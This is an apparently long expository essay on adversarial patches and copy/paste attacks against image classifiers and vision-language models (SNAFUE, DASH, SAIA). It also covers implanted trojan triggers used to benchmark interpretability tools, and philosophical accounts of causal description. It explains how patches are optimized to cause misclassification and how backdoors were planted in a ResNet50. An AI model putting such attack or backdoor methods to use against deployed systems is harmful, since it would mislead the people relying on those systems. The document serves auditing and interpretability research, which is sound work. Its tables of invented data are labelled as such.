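To measure what each component of the patch attack contributes, Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of it. One version was a pixel-level patch, with no generator and no disguise terms. For each version, they chose target classes at random until they had 250 patches that the classifier did not label as the target when given the patch alone. They then averaged the classifier's confidence in the target over 100 photographs per patch.

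The pixel-level patches had the weakest effect of the seven, which is surprising because an attacker who can set every pixel has more patches to choose from than one limited to what a generator can draw. The random distortions may explain this, since blurring removes fine static but leaves large shapes intact. Making the patches describable did not make them weaker in this test.

The researchers also pasted in ordinary pictures of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch. Mean confidence in the target was only 0.0024 with these pictures and 0.0018 with crops from the centre of such pictures. An even split among 1,000 labels would give 0.001, so a small picture of the target has almost no effect on the label. It is therefore very unlikely that the attacks succeed simply because the patch contains a small likeness of the target.

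To test the patches physically, the researchers made 100 more disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest mean confidence, and photographed each one next to nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The classifier had labelled every object correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the mean confidence in the target was 0.312, so the patches kept more than half of their effect in print. The standard deviation was 0.318, so the patches had little effect in some photographs. The 90 photographs are not independent tests because they share patches and objects. The result shows that some of these patches survive printing, a new camera angle and new lighting, but it does not show how often a typical patch would, because only the ten best of 100 were printed.

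Some of the patches also transfer between models. The researchers optimized 64 patches of each of two kinds against a group of networks that did not include ResNet50, then tested them on ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1.

### The bee, the traffic light and the fly

The most useful part of the study is what the researchers did after optimizing patches that cause ResNet50 to label photographs of bees as flies. A pixel-level patch for this task had fine, busy patterns with no coherent objects, but the feature-level patches contained coloured circles. The circles suggested a traffic light, so the researchers pasted a photograph of one into a photograph of a bee. The classifier's output changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

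They call this a copy/paste attack, in which one natural image is pasted into another so that the model misclassifies the result. The attack tests the interpretation, which could easily have been wrong. A successful patch shows that something in the patch changes the label, but "coloured circles" is a person's guess about what that something is. Because the patch came from a search over values that affect this particular classifier, it could contain a hidden motif that causes the error while the circles do nothing. Nobody optimized the photograph of the traffic light against the classifier, so although it has the circles, there is no particular reason for it to contain the motif. If the circles were irrelevant, the paste should have failed, as small pasted pictures usually do.

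Pasting a traffic light into the picture is also closer to an intervention a developer can use, because someone can detect traffic lights, photograph them or look for them in the training data. But a traffic light has properties besides coloured circles, and separating their effects takes further controls.

The published examples were selected for their strength. For each pair of classes except one, the researchers tried up to ten natural images as patches. They pasted the chosen image into 50 photographs of the source class and displayed the six in which confidence in the target class rose most. The average confidences printed with the examples also cover only those six. The bee classified as a fly at 97% confidence therefore shows that a traffic light can make the model mistake a bee for a fly, but a developer would need the results for all 50 photographs to know how often this happens.

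Another pair of classes shows what the patches add to older methods. Patches that make the classifier mistake Indian elephants for African elephants suggested that pasting in a blue object would do the same, and it did. For comparison, the researchers generated images that maximize the classifier's score for a class without starting from a photograph, an approach close to earlier work on copy/paste attacks. They found no more blue in the images for "African elephant" than in those for "Indian elephant", and only limited evidence of traffic lights in the images for "fly". Blue matters when an elephant is already in the picture, so a search that ignores the rest of the picture will probably miss its effect.

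The exception was an attempt to turn traffic lights into flies. The patches for this task looked different from the patches for bees, which supports the idea that the effective feature depends on the source class. But two of the same researchers later reported that the pasted examples had failed to cause the intended misclassification. The finding from the bee photographs therefore applies to traffic lights in pictures of bees and does not extend to a general link between traffic lights and flies.

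### An automated search for natural patches

In the bee example, a person had to look at the patches, think of an object and find a picture of it. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates these steps with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding is the list of numbers that a network's last internal layer produces for a picture. The network produces similar outputs for pictures with similar embeddings, even if the pictures look different to a person.

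SNAFUE uses BigGAN, as before, to make 30 synthetic patches for a pair of source and target classes, and keeps the ten strongest. It then compares their embeddings with those of 265,457 candidate patches, nearly all of them natural images, and selects the 300 most similar. It excludes any picture for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely labels, because a developer would learn nothing from a picture of the target. Finally, it pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in the target class.

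The researchers define a patch's success rate as the share of photographs that get the target label with the patch, minus the share that get it without the patch. The subtraction matters for similar classes. If the classifier labels 10% of photographs of envelopes as cartons without a patch and 60% with one, the success rate is 50%.

They first tried to reproduce all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, three of them from the 2021 study. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, and in most cases the patches resembled the ones people had chosen. This is good evidence that the earlier successes did not depend on the particular photographs used.

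The researchers then ran SNAFUE in a much larger trial of 5,000 class pairs, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five that the network, a ResNet18, most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches SNAFUE found, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%, and 963 of the pairs had at least one such patch. In all but one pair, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph.

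As a control, the SNAFUE paper tested patches cut from the centre of target-class pictures and screened in the same way. Of these, 10.4% had a success rate of at least 50%, a larger share than for SNAFUE's patches of unrelated objects. This is what one would expect of a sensible classifier, so the control is something like an upper limit for SNAFUE. Measuring how much the embeddings contribute would require comparing SNAFUE with 300 random pictures that went through the same screening.

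The test was easier for natural patches here than in the earlier study, where their mean confidence was 0.0024, so the 10.4% does not contradict that result. The earlier study chose target classes at random, did not screen the natural patches, and used patches that covered about 6% of the image. Here the classes were ones the network already confused, only the best ten of 300 patches counted, and each patch covered about 15% of the image.

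Natural patches rarely work when the classes are unrelated. The researchers paired ten kinds of clothing, which often appear on people, with ten traffic classes such as "street sign" and "fire engine", because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian is a serious danger. Across the 100 pairs, only one of 1,000 natural patches had a success rate of at least 50%. Synthetic patches for the same pairs usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs.

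For clothing and traffic, the generator produced patches that fooled the network, but SNAFUE's search through a quarter of a million pictures found almost no real objects that did the same. Either the collection lacks the right objects, SNAFUE missed them, or no ordinary object has the effect. Until someone finds such an object, the developer has evidence that the network is vulnerable to deliberate attack, but little evidence that people will trigger the flaw by accident.

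Many results among similar classes are easy to describe. A cat makes the network label an envelope as a carton, and a young child makes it label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute failures like these to the training data, in which cats presumably often sit in cartons and children often ride tricycles. Other failures seem to come from how the network represents pictures, such as treating black and white birds like killer whales or parallel lines like spatulas. The two kinds of failure would need different repairs, but the researchers inferred these causes from the pictures and did not test them by changing the data.

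Some sets of patches are hard to describe. In an attack that makes a model mistake a redbone for a vizsla, both brown dog breeds, the ten patches share brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody can tell by looking which of these matters. Automating the description with a captioning model and ChatGPT worked for the cats and the children. For the black and white birds, it produced a caption about birds in various settings but left out the colours, which the researchers considered essential.

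### Implanted flaws as a test of the tools

This doesn't show whether these methods find the flaws that are there. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a naturally trained classifier, so nobody can count the ones a method missed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by implanting 12 known flaws, called trojans, in a ResNet50. Each trojan was designed to make the network give a particular wrong output in response to a particular trigger. The researchers implanted them by training the network further on ImageNet with a small number of altered or relabelled photographs. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

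| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A green star makes a wallet an "orangutan" | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in the style of another picture | A jellybean style makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is already in the photograph | A fork makes any photograph a "cicada" | 30.8–42.8% |

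Nine tools then generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger. They included the 2021 feature-level method, SNAFUE, a pixel-level patch, and a new version of the feature-level method that retrains the generator to produce many different patches. Ten groups of 100 people each saw the pictures from one tool, or from all nine together, and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

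Both feature-level methods and SNAFUE were among the best tools, as was a method that visualizes what most activates the output for the target class. But no single tool helped people choose the right trigger more than half of the time on average, and none worked on the style triggers. The group that saw all the pictures together did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. So if a developer audits a model with one tool and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model has no flaws.

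Tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the output had an easier task, because they received photographs that already contained the trigger. The researchers tested 16 of these tools, and only one consistently matched the trigger's location better than a simple edge detector.

Implanted flaws may well be easier to find than real ones. Casper and colleagues point out that implanting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association between trigger and output, and flaws that arise in ordinary training may involve weaker associations. The tools and participants also had information that a developer with a new model would lack. The tools received the target class, and the source class where the trojan had one, while the participants knew that a trigger existed and that it was among eight options.

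*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition the next year that set a harder task and produced better results. The previous best tool had helped people find the trigger 49% of the time, and Yun and co-workers set a new record with a modified version of the feature-level generator. Entrants also had to guess four secret triggers without any options to choose from. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and two of the five entries found all four.

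Both of those entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which made the implanted association stand out from the thousands that any ImageNet classifier learns. The entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon trigger. For the trojan that made a potted plant produce the label "punching bag", its guess was boxing gloves, which any classifier would reasonably associate with a punching bag. A developer looking for a flaw that arose in ordinary training has no clean copy of the model to compare with, so the success of the two best entries may not carry over. No method has yet found the style triggers reliably.

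### Diffusion models and language models

Casper and colleagues expected their method to improve with better image generators. Researchers have since moved to diffusion models, which produce pictures from text descriptions by removing noise. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) is an early example. Its method finds objects that push CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, towards a wrong label, then has an image generator draw them together with the correct object. When the aim was to make CLIP mistake a ship for a truck, the method produced 5.7 successful images on average, and the comparison methods produced none.

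The strongest successor so far goes from generated images back to real ones, as SNAFUE does, but on a far larger scale. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, study vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The failure they look for is a "yes" to the question "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard. They adjust the input of a diffusion model to minimize

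−log p("yes") − log(1 − q)

where p("yes") is the probability that the model answers "yes" and q is the confidence of a separate object detector that the object is present. An image with no leopard, for which p is 0.9 and q is 0.05, has a loss of about 0.16. If the diffusion model simply draws a leopard, q might rise to 0.9, and the second term alone is then 2.3. The detector has the same job as the term in the 2021 penalty that keeps a patch from looking like its target.

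DASH then uses the generated image as a search query. It makes 50 such images for each object and, for each image, retrieves the 20 most similar real pictures from a collection of billions. It keeps the pictures for which the model answers "yes" and the detector finds no object, looks for more pictures like those, and groups the successful ones into clusters. A second version starts from text queries that a language model writes without access to the model under test.

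Across 380 objects and three models, the two versions together found more than 19,000 clusters containing over 950,000 images. For PaliGemma, one of the models, the optimized queries found 3,895 clusters and the text queries found 1,892. The text queries tended to find associations people would guess, such as between ptarmigans and the mountainsides where they live. The optimized queries also found strange ones. For example, PaliGemma reports a leopard in pictures of beads, and another model reports a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs and bare feet.

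These numbers depend on the detector, so Augustin and colleagues checked ten images for each object by hand. They found the object in 5.2% of these images and judged another 7.8% ambiguous, so most of DASH's failures are real. They also checked the errors reported for the same model on POPE, an older benchmark, and found the object in 25.5% of them.

The failures also transfer to models that took no part in the search, which gave the wrong answer on 11% to 60% of the images on average. Some of these models differ in only one component, so comparing them is close to swapping that component within a single model. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT share a vision component but use different language models, and their error rates on the pictures from PaliGemma's optimized queries were 43%, 23% and 22%. The version with the highest rate also answered "yes" most often when the object was present, so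 part of the difference is a general tendency to answer "yes". Still, a developer would be wrong to attribute the failures to the vision component alone.

DASH avoids the worry about hidden motifs because its clusters contain real pictures that nobody optimized. But it does not compare each picture with a version that lacks the suspect feature. DASH suggests that the model may have learned to associate beads with leopards from "leopard beads", which have a leopard-like pattern. The cluster fits this explanation but does not test it, so the developer learns which pictures fail and still has to work out the cause.

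Other recent tools are designed to produce the description itself. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the words of a prompt until a diffusion model draws pictures that a classifier assigns to a chosen class. A language model then summarizes what the pictures have in common. For 15 classes that depend on spurious features, an average of 63.0% of the pictures activated the class, compared with 43.1% when the prompt was just the class name. Results varied so much between classes that 15 are too few to establish the size of the advantage. In a separate check, adding the main visual cue from each written report to the prompt raised the classifier's response, which suggests that the language model had not invented the cue.

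*UNBOX* (2026) needs only the classifier's outputs. It found that the class "horizontal bar" frequently responds to straight lines, often the edge of an unrelated object. Some researchers now train a model to write questions that a vision-language model will get wrong. The question writer in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and the failures it found involved 11 skills that no alternative had tested. *FuzzingRL* (2026) describes a similar approach that alters both pictures and questions.

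The closest automated counterpart to the bee experiment is SAIA, an agent described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025). It is built from a language model that can generate and edit pictures and run them through the model under test. The agent proposes a claim about a feature, such as "the model scores teddy bears higher in classrooms", and tests it. It then has an image generator draw one set of teddy bears with the feature and another without it. If the two sets' scores do not differ enough, the agent revises the claim and starts again. In one case it replaced "educational settings" with "a child interacting with the bear", because the highest-scoring pictures had children in them.

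The two sets also differ in many other ways, so the test compares averages, as a drug trial does, rather than editing a single photograph. The claim it tests could still fail. For real models, SAIA reported that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers. A developer of driving software could act on the YOLOv8 finding, since people also step into the road where there is no crosswalk.

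The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models they had built to depend on known features. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of three simpler methods. SAIA did worse when the dependence was unusual, as in an apron detector that responds more to men, probably because the language model's priors limit what it proposes.

Ten more models each depended on two features. Five of them gave a high score only when both features were present, for example when a bench was wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both features in four of these. For the other five, either feature was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. Li and colleagues think the agent usually stopped after finding one feature that worked. A developer who received such a report would learn that wooden benches produce a high score, but not that a metal bench on a beach does too.

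## From one failure to a general claim: which property is the cause

The pasted traffic light is a persuasive failure because anyone can see what changed. A developer who watches "bee" turn into "fly" will probably conclude that the classifier associates traffic lights with flies. The reasoning has six steps:

1. The tester changed the input.
2. Nothing else changed.
3. The label changed.
4. So the change to the input caused the new label.
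5. The change consisted of adding a traffic light.
6. So the new label appeared because the added object was a traffic light, and other traffic lights should have the same effect.

Step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3 because a classifier's output depends only on its weights and input, and the tester can easily check both.

Step 6 does not follow from steps 4 and 5. "The man in the blue shirt broke the window" can be true even if the shirt had nothing to do with it. The edit that caused the error added a traffic light, but it also added coloured circles, a dark upright box and some hard edges, and it hid part of the photograph. These descriptions fit the edit equally well but lead to different predictions about the next photograph.

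Each of these five properties (the colours, the round shapes, the box, the edges and the covering) can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. The tester has seen only two of them, because the original photograph has none of the properties and the pasted one has all five. Any claim about which property matters is a claim about the other 30, except for a few that are impossible to draw, such as a coloured circle that covers nothing.

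### What a single case leaves out

A single case does not show how much each property contributes or whether some properties have an effect only in combination, so White and d'Avila Garcez want an equation to support it.

Pasting in more traffic lights would not show whether colour or roundness causes the error. If the colours and round shapes always appear together and the classification changes to "fly" for 60% of the photographs, an equation that attributes all 60 percentage points to colour fits exactly as well as one that attributes them all to roundness. The equation-fitting methods that White and d'Avila Garcez recommend assume that each cause can vary independently of the others, so the tester has to vary the traffic light's colours and shapes separately.

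The cases they criticize, such as the salary that would have won a rejected applicant the loan, go by the name of counterfactual explanations. A program can search for them and for adversarial examples in the same way, by finding the input x′ that minimizes

d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y*)

Here d measures how far x′ is from the original input x, d′ measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired output y*, and λ balances the two distances. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent but differ in semantics, that is, in whether the changed quantities mean something to a person. If they are right, an adversarial example becomes an explanation once someone can interpret the change.

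Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees and argues that the model must misclassify an adversarial example, whereas it can classify a counterfactual explanation correctly or incorrectly. If a classifier were always right, a search could still find the picture of a 9 that most resembles a given 3, which would be a counterfactual explanation, but it could not find an adversarial example. Whether the changed variable is meaningful does not distinguish the two either, since a loan applicant who gets the loan by falsely reporting two extra pets has attacked the model through a variable that everyone understands.

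Freiesleben also draws a lesser distinction, which is more useful for finding the cause. A counterfactual explanation has to be the closest input with a different output, while an attack only has to be close enough to work. Suppose two altered loan applications are both approved. They contain the same changes, except that the second also changes the applicant's gender from female to male, which has no effect on this model. Someone who sees only the second application will take gender for a cause. The pasted traffic light carries the same risk, because nobody reduced it to the smallest change that works and some of its properties may be irrelevant. Minimizing pixel distance would not help, because the smallest change by that measure is usually the faint noise of a pixel-level attack.

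### Hidden motifs

Casper and colleagues ask whether their patches work because of their "interpretable qualities" or because of "hidden motifs". Hidden motifs are a reasonable worry because relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks learn from patterns people cannot see.

The image generator is one possible source of the failure. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes checkerboard patterns in early generators' images, which engineers traced to the step size of one operation. A generator could leave subtler marks that affect a classifier, and a search that rewards any effect on the classifier would keep them.

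Replacing the patch with an ordinary photograph of a traffic light removes most of this risk. Some risk remains if the tester picks the most effective photographs from a large pool, as SNAFUE does, because a photograph may succeed due to some peculiarity other than the traffic light. The tester can guard against this by testing new photographs chosen only because they show a traffic light.

Two further tests distinguish the visible feature from a possible motif. The tester can redraw just the circles by hand, leaving out everything else in the patch. The tester can also cut the patch into small tiles and shuffle them, which destroys the circles but keeps the colours and fine textures. If the shuffled patch still produces "fly" and the drawing does not, the circles were not the cause.

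### Why pasting is not a clean intervention

Like the strip of tape, a pasted traffic light changes the colours, shapes and edges in the image and covers part of it, all at once. Pasting it therefore isolates the effect of that particular patch, but not the effect of a traffic light being present.

There are also many ways to add a traffic light. It can be near or far, lit or unlit, seen from the front or the side. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a well-known medical case of the same problem. Total cholesterol combines a type that raises the risk of heart disease with one that does not, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type goes up. The paper traces the problem to the choice of variable and notes that it would remain even without confounding and random error.

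A single successful paste can meet the minimal standard for a causal claim. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, also describes a stronger standard, under which every intervention that changes X from one given value to another must have the same effect on Y. Woodward accepts both as ways to make causal language precise, but mostly uses the weaker one because the stronger would count many ordinary causal claims as false. A developer who wants to predict the effect of the next traffic light needs something closer to the stronger standard.

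### An invented control experiment

The invented experiment below shows how a tester could separate the properties of the pasted traffic light. The tester collects 200 photographs that the classifier labels "bee". The tester then pastes five patches into each photograph, one at a time, all the same size and in the same place, and counts how often each patch changes the label to "fly".

| Patch (invented data) | Coloured | Has circles | Shows a traffic light | Labelled "fly" |
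|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a traffic light | yes | yes | yes | 60% |
| Coloured circles on plain grey | yes | yes | no | 58% |
| Coloured squares on plain grey | yes | no | no | 12% |
| The traffic light in grey | no | yes | yes | 8% |
| Plain grey patch | no | no | no | 3% |

All five patches hide the same part of the photograph, and the plain grey one produces "fly" only 3% of the time, so covering that part explains very little. Removing everything from the traffic light except the coloured circles lowers the rate of "fly" by 2 points, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 photographs. Removing the colour lowers it by 52 points, even though the patch still looks like a traffic light, so "traffic light" is the wrong description of the cause.

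Neither colour nor roundness is enough on its own. The coloured squares score 9 points above the grey patch's 3%, and the grey traffic light scores 5 points above it. If the two contributions were just added together, the coloured circles would score 3 + 9 + 5 = 17%. They score 58%, so 41 points depend on colour and roundness occurring together. White and d'Avila Garcez warn that a single case cannot reveal this kind of interaction.

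The description "coloured circles" still holds for this classifier and photographs of bees. The result also counts against a hidden motif as the cause, because the tester drew the circles in a graphics program, so they could not contain a motif from an optimized patch.

The description "coloured circles" could still be too broad, because it has been tested only against the alternatives somebody thought of. If the network responds to a red disc as it would to a fly's eye, a single red circle should have the effect and a green one should not. The grey traffic light also includes the box as well as the circles, so the tester should add plain grey circles to find out whether the box was suppressing their effect.

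### Proportionality

A proportional description of a cause includes all the detail that is relevant to the effect and no more. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) bases proportionality on whether changes in the cause "line up" with changes in the effect. In the standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets is shown a scarlet one and pecks. The target's being scarlet did cause the peck, but "red" is a better description of the cause.

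Yablo's test compares a description of the cause with a broader and a narrower one. "Red" passes because the pigeon would not have pecked if the target had been coloured but not red, and would still have pecked if it had been red but not scarlet. "Scarlet" fails because the pigeon also pecks at other shades of red, and "coloured" fails because the pigeon does not peck at blue targets.

In the invented experiment, "traffic light" fails as "scarlet" did, because coloured circles without a traffic light have almost the same effect. "Coloured patch" fails as "coloured" did, because the squares have little effect. "Coloured circles" passes, although the test here compares rates, not certainties.

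A pixel-by-pixel description of the same patch is far too specific. A patch that covers a sixteenth of a 224-by-224-pixel picture contains 9,408 numbers. Moving it one pixel to the left changes many of the picture's values, yet Casper and colleagues made patches that work at random positions. A list of exact values would not show that the patch has a similar effect in all these positions.

For a pixel-level attack, the answer is different. In the earlier linear example, the attack changes each value by some amount δᵢ, and the score shifts by

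Σ wᵢδᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight on that value. Two patterns with the same sum shift the score equally, however different they look. Patterns with different sums shift it differently, even if each value changes by the same amount. The sum is therefore a proportional description of the cause. "Faint static" is too broad, because random static has almost no effect, and the full list of changes is too specific. Nobody could recognize this sum by looking at a parcel, so proportionality does not always favour a description in everyday words.

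*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) rigorously defines the visual cause of a behaviour for cases where researchers have to construct the causal variable from pixels. Many standard machine learning methods find features that correlate with a behaviour, but some of those features do not cause it. The paper proves a theorem that links correlated features to causal ones, which reduces the number of experiments needed to find the cause. It also proposes a procedure that identifies the visual cause automatically by learning to alter images.

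### The variables problem

Yablo's test compares descriptions that someone has already proposed. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism cannot adequately restrict which descriptions are compared, because it accepts anything with at least two values as a variable. She criticizes Woodward's earlier definition of proportionality, which requires that alternative values of the cause match alternative values of the effect.

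She defines a variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the match is perfect and the definition gives no reason to prefer "red or not red". A tester can do the same with the bee photographs by defining a variable whose two values are one exact traffic light patch and one exact grey patch. If the first produces "fly" and the second does not, this variable is as proportional as "coloured circles or no coloured circles".

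Requiring the variable's values to cover every way the effect could come about or fail to would rule out the scarlet and cyan variable. But it would also rule out "red or not red", because tickling the pigeon's chin or stimulating its cerebellum might also make it peck. The best description of the cause would become "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation". Similarly, an ecologist who attributes a fall in rabbit numbers to a rise in foxes would have to write "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake".

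Franklin-Hall then considers stability, which favours relationships that need fewer background conditions. Each item on the long list needs conditions of its own, but one can write those into the list, as in "a red target in good light, or food in moving air". The result depends on no outside conditions, but we learn little more from it than that the pigeon pecks in the circumstances in which it pecks. One can easily define such a variable for a classifier by giving it one value for every input that the model labels "fly" and another for all the rest. This variable fits the model's behaviour without exception but doesn't help the developer.

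Franklin-Hall concludes that the restriction must come from somewhere else. Philosophers could require that variables correspond to natural properties, though she suspects this would only copy what scientists already do. Or they could prefer variables that people can manipulate, a proposal she credits to the philosopher John Campbell.

### Woodward's replies

Woodward concedes that the earlier definition fails. Under the replacement, a causal claim can be defective in two ways: it can assert a dependence that does not exist or omit one that does. Among claims that are true by the minimal standard, we should prefer, other things being equal, those that more fully represent what the effect depends on. The scarlet and cyan variable does badly because it omits crimson targets that get a peck and yellow ones that do not. The variable built from two exact patches likewise omits the drawn circles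 and the squares.

In Woodward's view, the long list fails because it merges variables that someone can set independently. An experimenter can change the target's colour without tickling the pigeon, and a blindfold blocks the effect of colour but not the effect of tickling. A single variable with the values "some item on the list" and "none" cannot represent this independence. Likewise, blurring a classifier's input may remove the static of a pixel-level attack but leave coloured circles in place, so a developer who puts both under "inputs that produce fly" loses the information that they are separate problems.

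Woodward also claims less for higher-level descriptions than Franklin-Hall asks for. A list of every shade, marked to show which ones the pigeon pecks at, captures the dependence as well as "red" does. "Red" is permissible because, once the higher-level variable has its value, further variation in the detailed variables makes no difference to the effect. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Similarly, a physicist can usually explain a gas's behaviour by its temperature and ignore the individual molecules. In the invented experiment, the rest of the traffic light is approximately irrelevant once the coloured circles are present. Conditional irrelevance is a fact about the system that a tester can check, so the choice of description is not just a matter of taste.

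Another of Woodward's arguments applies less neatly to networks. Woodward ranks only explanations that somebody can produce, which excludes, for example, deriving stock prices from particle physics. But a tester can calculate any label from the weights in a fraction of a second. Each calculation gives the network's label for one picture, so it adds another case without showing a pattern. To see the pattern, the tester has to sort the pictures by some property, such as having circles or squares, which reintroduces a higher-level variable.

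These replies answer the examples, but the objection still has some force because the new rule gives no guidance on which variables to try. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, defends several criteria for choosing them within an interventionist framework. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* recommends justifying the choice by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. Testers already work within similar limits, since they try the properties they can name and edit, but the real cause may be a property they can't name or edit.

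### Which patterns carry over to new cases

A well-chosen variable must still carry over to pictures nobody has tested. Buckner connects this with what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it, so every green emerald examined before t is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet the two lead to opposite predictions for emeralds dug up after t. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that one may extend them from observed cases to new ones. He found no principled way to identify them and concluded that people favour "green" only because they have always used it.

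The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner observes that this gives people a practical reason to trust their sense of similarity, but does not rule out that other predicates are projectible too. Networks may have learned some of these, such as the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, which people can't recognize but which help classify new photographs.

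Buckner warns against treating usefulness as proof that such a feature is real. Besides signal and noise, there are artifacts, which the method of observation creates but which can still predict well. A lens flare contains information about where the light is, but most of its visual properties depend on the lens. Buckner also describes a stretch of forest on a cycling route in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. On that route, the aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

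A pattern that people cannot perceive is not necessarily an artifact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most humans. What counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose. For example, the 2009 film *Star Trek* has lens flares because the director wanted them.

Buckner proposes three ways to make progress. Researchers should classify these features and trace which design choices produce them. They should look for the same feature with several methods, since a pattern that recurs is less likely to come from any one of them. They should also intervene to test whether a pattern is real. Medicine that stops the aura doesn't change the forest, but if changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features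 did much worse outside supervised learning, which suggests that at least some of them depend on the method.

Removing the aura does not change the forest, but it may well change whether the cyclist stops. Similarly, a pattern can cause the label "fly" even if it is an artifact with no counterpart in real flies. To find out whether it causes the failure, testers need to change the pattern and see what happens to the label. Whether it is an artifact matters separately, for predicting whether a model built by another method will have the same flaw.

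### Does being describable make a feature the cause?

Naming a feature is not the same as finding the cause, though feature-level attacks can give that impression. In the invented experiment, "traffic light" is a clear description, but removing everything specific to traffic lights barely affects the result. SAIA's first explanation of the teddy bear scores, "educational settings", was just as clear, but the agent had to replace it. A cause can also lack an everyday name, like the weighted sum in the linear example, which predicts the score exactly.

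Whether a property can be described also depends on the viewer. Buckner reports an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at adversarial images, many of which looked like nonsense, and guessed which labels a machine would assign. They did better than chance for most of the images, so some attacks that look meaningless at first contain something people can pick up. Their success does not establish that the machine used the same cue; testing that would require changing the cue and rerunning the model.

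A name does make such a test easier to arrange. Someone who describes a patch as "coloured circles" can draw new circles in different sizes and colours, and another person can repeat the test from that description alone. A pattern of static is easy to scale up or down, but finding a new example of the same kind usually means running the attack again, and the attack will return whatever changes the label, whether or not the tester's explanation is correct.

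## Stability: how widely the claim holds and whether it states its limits

In the invented experiment, drawn circles changed the model's answer from "bee" to "fly" almost as often as the traffic light did, which supports the claim that coloured circles cause the error. But every photograph showed a bee. The claim could fail if the developer's next pictures show other animals, come from a different camera or go to a retrained model.

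Suppose the tester repeats the experiment on 200 photographs each of bees, wasps, beetles and dogs, all of which the classifier labels correctly when they have no patch.

| Photographs (invented data) | "Fly" with a plain grey patch | "Fly" with a traffic light | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 3% | 60% | 57 points |
| Wasps | 4% | 45% | 41 points |
| Beetles | 8% | 10% | 2 points |
| Dogs | 1% | 1% | 0 points |

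The grey patch hides the same part of the picture as the traffic light, so the difference between them is the effect of the traffic light. For the beetles, covering part of the insect produces most of the errors, and with 200 photographs the remaining 2 points could easily be chance. Without the grey patch for comparison, the beetle errors would look like a milder case of the same flaw.

### Stability, invariance and average strength

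Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (*Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, 2018) call a causal generalization stable to the extent that it holds in many background circumstances, particularly ones that people consider important. In the claim "a pasted traffic light makes the classifier output 'fly'", the patch is the cause and the label is the effect, so the animal, the lighting and the model version are background.

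Invariance concerns changes to the cause itself. The equation for the linear classifier's score was invariant. It was also stable across photographs but not across models, because retraining would change its weights. For the traffic light, trying one, two or three lamps tests invariance, and trying other animals tests stability. Philosophers have not always distinguished the two terms. Woodward's *Law and Explanation in Biology* is subtitled "Invariance is the Kind of Stability That Matters".

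Stability also differs from average strength. Averaged over the four animals, the traffic light raises the rate of "fly" by 25 points. A patch that raised it by 25 points on every animal would be equally strong on average but more stable. A developer who knew only the average would expect the traffic light to cause errors on a quarter of the dog photographs, when it causes none, and would underestimate its effect on bees by 32 points. Blanchard and colleagues note that all the probabilistic measures of causal strength they know of have this limitation, because these measures average over a population.

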